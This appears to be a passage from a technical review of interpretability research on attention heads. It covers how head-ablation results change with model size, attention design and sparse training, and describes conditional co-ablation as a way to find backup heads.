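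The results are less clear with a lower selectivity threshold. In Pythia-1B, Xu had to remove 11 heads, some with a selectivity as low as 10, before accuracy reached zero. Intact accuracy was 4.05%, but in eight control draws that removed random heads from the same layers, it ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Since removing random heads can raise accuracy severalfold, a fall of a few percentage points is hard to interpret.

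A bigger model does not necessarily have more attention heads, because designers choose the number. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads, each of them wider. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) used a controlled comparison of small models to count retrieval heads, which find and copy information from far back in a long text. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as models with more, narrower ones, so a larger share of their heads did retrieval.

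Xu reports one share that seems stable across model sizes, with between 17% and 19% of heads doing identifiable specialised work in models of 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. But the method partly guarantees this result, because it examined only the top 20.8% of heads (30 of 144 and 80 of 384) and most of those qualified. A separate method gave about 18% for the two Pythia models, but 25.8%, 4.7% and 27.3% for the three models in the 1-billion-parameter class.

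### Different training runs at one size

The number of heads involved can also vary between models of the same size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. The training text was simple stories, with occasional passages in which a secret code appeared and later had to be recalled. In one run, four heads in the first layer did the retrieval. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

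In another run, removing four heads from the last two layers cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and removing the same four first-layer heads as before cut it to 25.1%. That model spread the task over more heads than the other model did, although both had the same size and architecture. Most comparisons across sizes use one trained model per size, so they cannot separate an effect of scale from this kind of chance variation.

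### Telling word meanings apart

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared two Pythia models that are much further apart in size. They studied how a model settles the meaning of an ambiguous word from the word before it, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used 504 pairs of such sentences, for which people had rated how closely the two uses of the word were related, and measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the word in the two sentences. At each model's best layer, these distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

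Next, they picked heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it. They zeroed the weights that determine where each head attends, and did the same to other heads in the same layers as a control. In Pythia-14M, disabling the chosen heads reduced the explained variance by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the controls. In Pythia-410M, the difference was about 0.1 points, and at layer 24, the larger model's best layer, there was no difference.

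Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24. If a head's effect were proportional to its share of all heads, it would be 16 times smaller in the larger model. Head count could therefore explain much, but not all, of the 30-fold drop.

The heads in the larger model, Pythia-410M, looked better suited to the task, even though removing them had less effect. Several still attended to the clarifying word when other words separated it from the ambiguous one, as in "friendly sort of lamb", or when it was a verb instead of an adjective. No head in Pythia-14M passed all these tests. Rivière and Trott chose six heads in Pythia-410M largely because their attention was robust, and they acknowledge that these may not be the heads most involved in the original sentences. As with the five induction heads in GPT-2 medium, a weak effect could mean that other heads do the same job or that the researchers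 removed the wrong ones.

Disabling the six heads had a visible effect in the first 12 layers, but the effect faded after that. Later layers may have restored the missing information, or may have been getting it from other heads all along.

### What persists across Pythia sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison within one model family, studying circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: indirect object identification, matching a pronoun to a name's usual gender, completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one, and making a verb agree with its subject. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

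Larger models needed more components to reach that level. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. These correlations are the most direct support for the idea that circuits grow with scale, but they come from only a handful of model sizes. They measure how consistently circuit size rises with model size, but not how steeply. They also don't show whether circuits take up a larger or smaller share of a bigger model, or how much each head matters.

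The procedure the circuits carry out changed much less. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of the indirect object circuit, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and copy-suppression heads that set the final scores. To test each step, they ablated the heads responsible for it and compared the effect with that of ablating everything that could feed into the same point. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% at the final step.

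The circuits differ in some details. Pythia-160m's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy-suppression heads also help with the task in Pythia because they lower the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one.

The roles of individual heads were less stable than the procedure, even within one model. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while performance on the task held steady. Studying a small model would therefore show which kinds of head to look for in a larger one, but not where they are or how many to expect. Small models can do all four tasks, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

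A circuit with more heads does not necessarily repair itself better. Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the eligible heads in models of several sizes, choosing sets that included many of the ten heads most important for retrieving the right name. Other components made up for part of the loss at every size, but by less in the larger models. When they pruned random heads instead, average repair was close to zero and showed no trend with size. The result counts against the assumption that backups get steadily stronger as models grow, but it does not show that they get weaker, because pruning this many heads can also remove the ones that would have done the repairing.

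### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Head-level analysis has worked on at least one much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64). They examined how the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, particularly how it produces the letter of the right answer once it has identified that answer.

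Small models cannot do this. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters. The work went through five steps:

1. **Measure direct contributions.** For 128 questions, the researchers calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the right letter's logit above the average for A, B, C and D. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.
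2. **Test them one at a time.** They replaced each component's output with its output on a question with a different answer, and measured how far the model moved towards that answer.
3. **Test them together.** They replaced all 45 outputs at once. The model mostly switched to the other question's answer, with an accuracy close to normal.
4. **Sort the heads by attention.** Some attended to the correct letter, some to all four letters about equally, and some to one fixed letter whatever the answer was. A last group, late in the network, seemed to amplify information that was already there.
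5. **Work backwards.** They looked for earlier components that supplied the heads attending to the correct letter.

The single-component tests agreed only loosely with the direct contributions. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which is what self-repair would produce. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might tone down overconfident predictions. They also suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some results for individual letters. Head 18 in layer 24, however, had a total effect far above its direct contribution. It moves information about the content of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to find the letter.

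Those other heads, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the last position in the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. To choose where to attend, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these vectors to three dimensions without hurting performance. In one typical head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the cluster for the correct letter.

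The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item", and tested this by changing the prompts. Using different punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the letters A to D, so "finds the nth item" only partly describes what they do.

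The study is good evidence that having many heads does not rule out circuit analysis. The 32 heads are 0.6% of the total, and replacing them along with 13 MLP layers was enough to control the answer. The search began with direct contributions, which helped because a backup cannot hide a head found this way. But this choice also favours heads near the output, and the study only sketches Chinchilla's earlier steps. It also does not cover how the model determines the right answer, which is probably harder to trace.

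### Larger models since 2025

More recent work on models of 30 billion parameters or more has mostly studied groups of heads instead of single ones. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, tested models including Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with worked examples in the prompt. Their ablations suggest that previous-token heads in early layers make the internal vectors for prompts with different labels easier to separate, and that induction heads in later layers turn these vectors towards the directions that the model decodes as labels. Both kinds of head therefore still have a recognisable role at this size, but ablating whole groups does not show how much any one head matters.

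*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored every head in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on how strongly it retrieves information from far back in the text. Relatively few heads scored highly. Nearly all of them were in the second half of the network, and they were much the same from one document to another. This suggests that heads remain specialised in larger models. But a high-scoring head can still have a backup, so its score alone is not enough to tell whether removing it would change the output.

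The head-ablation comparisons described here within one model family stop at 2.8 billion parameters (Pythia-2.8B), and the head-level studies stop at 70 billion (Chinchilla). It is hard to say exactly how far these are from the frontier, because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a 2025 model with public weights, has about a trillion parameters, 14 times as many as Chinchilla and more than 350 times as many as Pythia-2.8B. However, Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure it is smaller than Chinchilla. The difference in training may matter more than the difference in size. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and was trained only to predict text, whereas developers now also train their models extensively to reason and to carry out long tasks.

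## How attention design and sparse training change the number of heads involved

Newer models differ from Pythia and Chinchilla in attention design as well as in size and training. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design is a better predictor than parameter count of how many heads a behaviour depends on. In the study, disrupting induction took 22 or 28 ablations in the larger Pythia models but 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5 models. At least part of this gap probably comes from what the study counts as one ablation.

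### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which are what it copies. A model that is generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head:

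output of query head *i* = softmax(*Q*ᵢ *K*₉ᵀ / √*d*) *V*₉, with *g* = ⌊*i* / *r*⌋ and *r* = *h* / *n*

Here *K*₉ and *V*₉ (the subscript stands for *g*) are the keys and values of the KV head that query head *i* uses. The layer has *h* query heads and *n* KV heads, *d* is the length of each query and key, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so *r* is 7 and query heads 0 to 6 all use KV head 0. These heads can still attend to different positions because each has its own queries.

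Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". The table shows how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of performance, starting with the most damaging. The fact-completion results use only facts that every model in the family knew, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

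| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

These numbers depend on more than model size. The induction count rises from 22 to 28 between the two larger Pythia models, but the total number of heads rises from 384 to 1,024, so the share needed falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. Prompt choice can matter even more than size. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all 357 facts it could recall, instead of the 84 that the smaller models could also recall, the number of heads needed fell from 93 to 4.

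### What one ablation removes

These counts are comparable only if one ablation removes a similar amount from each model. Venkatesh points out that ablating a KV head disrupts every query head that shares it, and considers this bottleneck part of why circuits in Qwen2.5 are concentrated. But the sharing also means that "one head" may be a larger unit in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

The paper's list of important heads suggests that each ablation zeroed values shared by six or seven query heads, disabling them all at once. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where six query heads share each KV head, the five top-ranked heads for indirect object identification are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0, which all use the same KV head. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share a KV head.

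If so, the comparison looks quite different when we count query heads:

- **Indirect object identification:** The single ablation in Qwen2.5-7B disabled 7 of 784 query heads (0.9%), compared with 3 of 1,024 (0.3%) in Pythia-6.9B. By this count, the Pythia circuit is the more concentrated one.
- **Induction:** Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The number would be smaller if some of the six shared a KV head.
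- **Facts:** Qwen2.5-7B still looks far more concentrated on the shared facts, with 7 query heads against 93. On the facts that each model knew individually, it is 7 against 4.

Counting KV heads is reasonable for some purposes. Qwen2.5-7B has 112 KV heads and 784 query heads, so searching the KV heads is quicker, and a backup in the same group cannot hide the effect of an ablation. But a low KV-head count does not show that the model uses fewer heads for the task. Ablating single query heads in Qwen2.5, or groups of seven heads in Pythia, would give a fairer comparison.

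### A task circuit or a general dependency

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important unit for both names and facts is in layer 0. Removing one KV head there from Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced accuracy on facts to 1.7% and changed the margin on indirect object identification from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model favoured the wrong name.

Layer 0 works directly on the token vectors, and every later layer depends on its output. A head there may do general processing that almost any task needs. Removing such a head would break both name and fact completion, even though the head is specific to neither. Venkatesh's controls removed a random head from the middle layers, or heads from other layers, and did no damage. They show that not all ablations cause the damage, but ablations in layer 0 might generally do so.

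Layer 0 can be fragile in other models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. The model was correct 80.5% of the time, but removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered its accuracy by an average of 57.5 percentage points. To rule out similar fragility in Qwen2.5, researchers could remove the other KV heads in layer 0 and measure how much each ablation harms predictions on unrelated text.

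A head that matters for many tasks can still do something relevant to each. Li and Subramani found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks they studied. One was an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to the start of the text whatever the task. Another attended to the digits in addition problems and to the names in indirect object identification. A head's appearance in every circuit is therefore a reason to investigate it further, but not enough to dismiss it.

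The type of ablation may matter too. Venkatesh zeroed the values, which can do damage beyond removing information. In preliminary tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and used zero ablation instead. The ranking of heads in these models may therefore depend on whether they are ablated with zeros or means.

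Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. Venkatesh does not list the objections about the size of the unit and about layer 0 as limitations, but they follow from the paper's results. The paper is also inconsistent about factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving eight ablations in the text and one in the table. The study shows that attention design affects what an ablation measures, but it does not show that grouped-query attention concentrates a computation in fewer heads.

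### One task in three models of similar size

Models can differ just as much without grouped-query attention. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, none of which shares keys and values between heads. The models had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43, and all three succeeded 99.6% of the time.

In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the first year, and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 0.6 in OLMo and 4.6 in OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

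The heads in OLMo did contribute, since removing them lowered the average margin between valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0. In OLMoE, the margin fell by 2.33, from about 4.8. Xu suggests that these models have a redundant design, in which losing the main heads weakens an ability without removing it. That may be right, but the result does not show that other heads took over, because a margin of 3 is enough for a correct answer even if no other heads compensate.

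Xu may also have missed some important heads by selecting heads based on their attention. In OLMoE, removing eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, more than removing the five heads chosen for the task. Removing previous-token heads made almost no difference to this task in the other two models.

Indirect object identification also depended on different heads in different models. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. Pythia also showed signs of redundancy among its later heads. Removing five heads that attend like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five that attend like S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Removing both groups together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model favour the wrong name on average.

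Across four tasks and three models, Xu found no two cases that relied on the same kind of head to a similar degree. Each model comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, a model's size and the task are not enough to predict how much five well-chosen heads will matter.

### Blue strawberries

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often a group of heads has an effect that no single head can produce. They studied vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They showed each model a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only the pictures for which the model correctly answered "red" to this question and "blue" when asked the colour of the strawberry in the picture.

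Lietzow and colleagues then looked for heads that helped the model answer from general knowledge. They zeroed these heads' outputs at the last token, first one at a time and then all at once, and counted how often the answer changed from the usual colour to the colour in the picture.

| Model | Query heads in total | Heads in the group | Answers changed by removing the group | Answers changed by removing the strongest head |
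|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 208 | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 672 | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-VL 3B | 576 | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 784 | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1,024 | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |

Of the changes that removing the whole group of heads produced in Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% could not be produced by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on architecture. Their results partly support this, since the strongest head has nearly three times as much effect in LLaVA-NeXT 7B as in Qwen-VL 7B, a model of about the same size.

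However, model size also seems to matter, and the 85.5% and 35.3% come from models that differ in size by more than a factor of two. In both families with two sizes, the strongest head has much less effect in the larger model. Its effect falls from 58.7% to 18.1% in PaliGemma and from 41.1% to 9.4% in Qwen-VL. This is some of the clearest evidence that single-head ablation becomes less informative as models grow, though it covers only one task and two pairs of models.

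These results also count against the idea that grouped-query attention concentrates a computation in one head. Like Qwen2.5-7B, the language model Venkatesh studied, Qwen-VL 7B has 28 layers with 28 query heads each. When Lietzow and colleagues removed its query heads one at a time, the computation looked widely distributed. The tasks differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the choice of unit explains part of Venkatesh's result.

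The 85.5% does not measure self-repair. Removing a single head still reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so each of many heads could be making a contribution too small to change the answer alone. Lietzow and colleagues call this compensation, but they did not test whether the remaining heads changed their outputs.

### What counts as a head in newer models

Several recent designs go further than grouped-query attention in what heads share, and some change what a head does.

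**Latent attention** compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, and every head in the layer reconstructs its own keys and values from it. Zeroing one head's output removes only that head, but changing the compressed vector affects all of them. Researchers therefore need to specify whether they ablated a head's output or the compressed vector, just as they need to distinguish between query heads and KV heads.

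**Compressed sparse attention** also merges information from different tokens. In the version *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, each layer combines the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. A separate indexer scores these entries and selects which ones the heads can read. All the query heads share each selected entry, which serves as both key and value.

The compression can be large. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers that select up to 512 entries and 20 that read a store compressed by a factor of 128. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a new version of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers and sliding-window attention, which covers only nearby tokens, in the other two.

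This makes it harder to identify heads by where they attend. For example, researchers recognise an induction head by seeing which single token it attends to, and they can't see that when an entry merges 128 tokens. Ablation results also become harder to interpret. If the indexer leaves out the relevant entry, none of the heads can read it, so a behaviour may depend on the indexer as much as on any head.

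**Linear attention** replaces the list of past tokens with a memory of fixed size. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the equations for one form, Kimi Delta Attention. At each token, the head lets parts of its memory matrix fade at different rates, then updates it:

new memory = *M* + β(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ

*M* is the memory after fading, and *k* and *v* are the current token's key and value. *Mk* is the value the memory already returns for that key, so the head stores only a correction, scaled by β. The head produces its output by looking up the current query in the memory, so it has no attention weights to show which earlier tokens the output came from. Zeroing the head's output at the last token leaves its memory intact, so it tests something different from clearing the memory.

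Many recent models combine several kinds of attention. The models in *FG²-GDN* (2026) have three linear-attention layers for every latent-attention layer, a pattern taken from Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. *HydraHead* (2026) mixes linear and standard heads within the same layer. Saying that a behaviour needs ten heads in such a model means little without also saying what kind of heads they are and what the ablation removed.

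### Training attention to be sparse

Researchers can train a model to use fewer connections instead of searching for a small circuit in an ordinary model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B after the models' original training.

They added a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training then minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a limit:

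minimise Σ E[open gates in each layer], subject to loss ≤ τ

The penalty grows automatically while the loss is below τ and shrinks when the loss is above it. By the end, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44%. The target loss was slightly higher than the original, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's.

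Although the penalty applies to connections, not heads, the number of heads needed for a task also fell. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the margin and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of it. For a prompt that repeats a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and 9 after. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

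They also examined individual links in attribution graphs, which map how strongly features affect one another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" raise the score of "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads accounted for 80% of that effect, compared with more than forty in the original. This prompt is an unusually clear case. Across ten graphs, the original model needed on average 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse one to account for 90% of a link.

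These results show that GPT-2 can do the same tasks with far fewer heads than it normally uses. But they don't identify which heads in the original model are unnecessary, because the training reorganises the computation. Only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted a model that is easier to understand, not a simplified picture of the original.

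A small circuit can still have backups. Keeping nine heads and freezing the rest shows that the nine are enough, but not that the model would fail without them. To find out whether sparse training makes single-head ablation more reliable, researchers would need to remove those heads one at a time while leaving the rest of the model unfrozen.

The training takes fairly little compute, at 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the texts used were only 64 and 512 tokens long. In a preliminary test with 8,192 tokens, a sparse Llama model with 1 billion parameters found hidden information about as well as a standard one. Draye and colleagues did not analyse the Llama model's circuits.

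### Training most weights to be zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went further and trained small models at OpenAI from scratch with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many components.

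The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that still performed well when every other unit was replaced with its average value. Each unit was much smaller than a head, for example a single neuron or a single dimension of a head's query, key or value. Among models with the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

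One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, and it uses just one head:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end, where the model predicts the matching one.

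In the sparsely trained model, removing the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, even with the rest of the model intact. Ablation is therefore much more informative in this model than in models where other components compensate. But its heads are smaller than usual, with 16 dimensions each compared with 64 in GPT-2 small, so head counts in the two models are not directly comparable.

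Some redundancy remained, so to get a clean circuit for counting nested brackets, Gao and colleagues removed a few duplicate components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make those mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that the search method can produce misleading circuits. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit, with about 30 units and over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 units.

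In another test, on a type of prompt that Drori had left out of the search, the full model predicted the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always predicted the wrong one. These circuits relied on a shortcut that worked only on the prompts used in the search.

The search can even make a distributed computation look concentrated. If many units each add a little to the right answer, removing most of them makes the final normalisation step amplify the few that remain. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Drori replaced removed units with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful results. The findings are a problem for the search method, but they don't show that sparse training itself fails.

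Sparse weights may also make models easier to understand without a search for circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models had roles that could be understood individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

The main obstacle is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

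They therefore tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used models with only four layers.

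## Removing heads in sets to expose backups

If one head takes over when another is gone, removing both at once reveals a dependence that removing either one alone does not. It is hard to know which heads to remove together. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, so testing its 5,120 heads one at a time takes 5,120 runs per prompt. Those heads form about 13.1 million pairs and 22 billion sets of three. Even testing every pair could miss some backups, because if any one of three heads can do a job, removing two of them changes nothing.

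One way to reduce the computation is to remove random sets of heads and infer the interactions statistically. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask random subsets of a model's inputs or components, fit decision trees to the resulting outputs, and read the strongest interactions off the trees. This works if only a few interactions matter and if the smaller subsets of an interacting group usually interact too, as the team found when masking parts of models' inputs. An earlier method needed about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many.

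Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It let them prune more heads than a method that scores each head separately. But the general algorithm draws its sets uniformly at random, so a typical set removes about half of the units under test. Heads may behave differently when that many are missing than when only a few are.

### Conditional co-ablation

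Gong and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, take a more targeted approach. The researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, which are heads already known to do the job, and the method looks for other heads that matter more once S is gone:

1. Run the intact model on some prompts and record the logits.
2. Remove each remaining head *u* on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Remove all of S together and record the logits as a new baseline.
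4. With S still removed, remove each head *u* as well and record the change from the new baseline.

Each head's score is the growth in its effect:

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect with S removed − size of *u*'s effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the weighted variance of the logit changes, averaged over prompts:

size = average of Σ *p*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *m*)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit, *p*ᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and *m* is the weighted mean of the changes. Subtracting *m* removes any shift that affects every logit equally, since such a shift does not change the probabilities. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher does not have to specify a right answer.

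With *N* candidate heads, the method takes 2*N* + 2 runs per prompt. For Chinchilla, that would be about 10,000 runs, compared with 13.1 million to test every pair of heads. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some evidence from the intact model cannot distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. The proof uses a small constructed model. Let *q* be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let *b* be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone removes the head:

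output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

While *q* is 1, the second term is zero, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. Any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect therefore rates the two heads equally. When *q* is 0, however, the backup supplies the entire output, while the irrelevant head still has no effect.

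The proof does not cover other kinds of evidence, such as where a head attends or which heads are active at the same time. Real backups also often do some work in the intact model. Head B in the earlier example contributes 0.5 even when head A is present:

| Heads removed | Logit margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – |
| A | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Removing B costs 0.5 when A is present and 1.9 when A is gone, because the margin then falls from 3.4 to 1.5. The growth of 1.4 is exactly the interaction between the two heads:

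interaction(A, B) = loss from both − loss from A − loss from B = 2.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.4

If a head's removal costs 0.8 whether or not A is present, its growth is zero, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues show that the same reasoning holds for larger primary sets. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of S. With two primary heads, A₁ and A₂:

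change = interaction(*u*, A₁) + interaction(*u*, A₂) + interaction(*u*, A₁, A₂)

If *u* acts only when both primary heads are removed, the first two terms are zero and the third contains the whole effect. A search through pairs would miss *u*, but removing all of S at once captures all three terms without calculating them separately.

The actual score compares squared effects, which favours heads that were already strong. On the margin alone, a head whose effect grows from 2.0 to 2.5 would score 2.25, while one whose effect grows from 0 to 1.4 would score only 1.96.

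### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues tested the method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They used the three main name movers as S and tried to recover the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
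| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate losses combined. The documented backups were only part of the response to losing the name movers, which had directly contributed 2.52 to the margin. With the name movers gone, the eight backups together contributed 1.11 more than before, and the other 133 heads together contributed 1.17 more. Some of that 1.17 probably came from the suppressing heads, which subtract less when the name movers are missing.

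The researchers measured recovery by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single-head ablation and 0.665 for the gradient method AtP*, the best of the attribution methods applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758. Most of the improvement over 0.758 therefore comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal.

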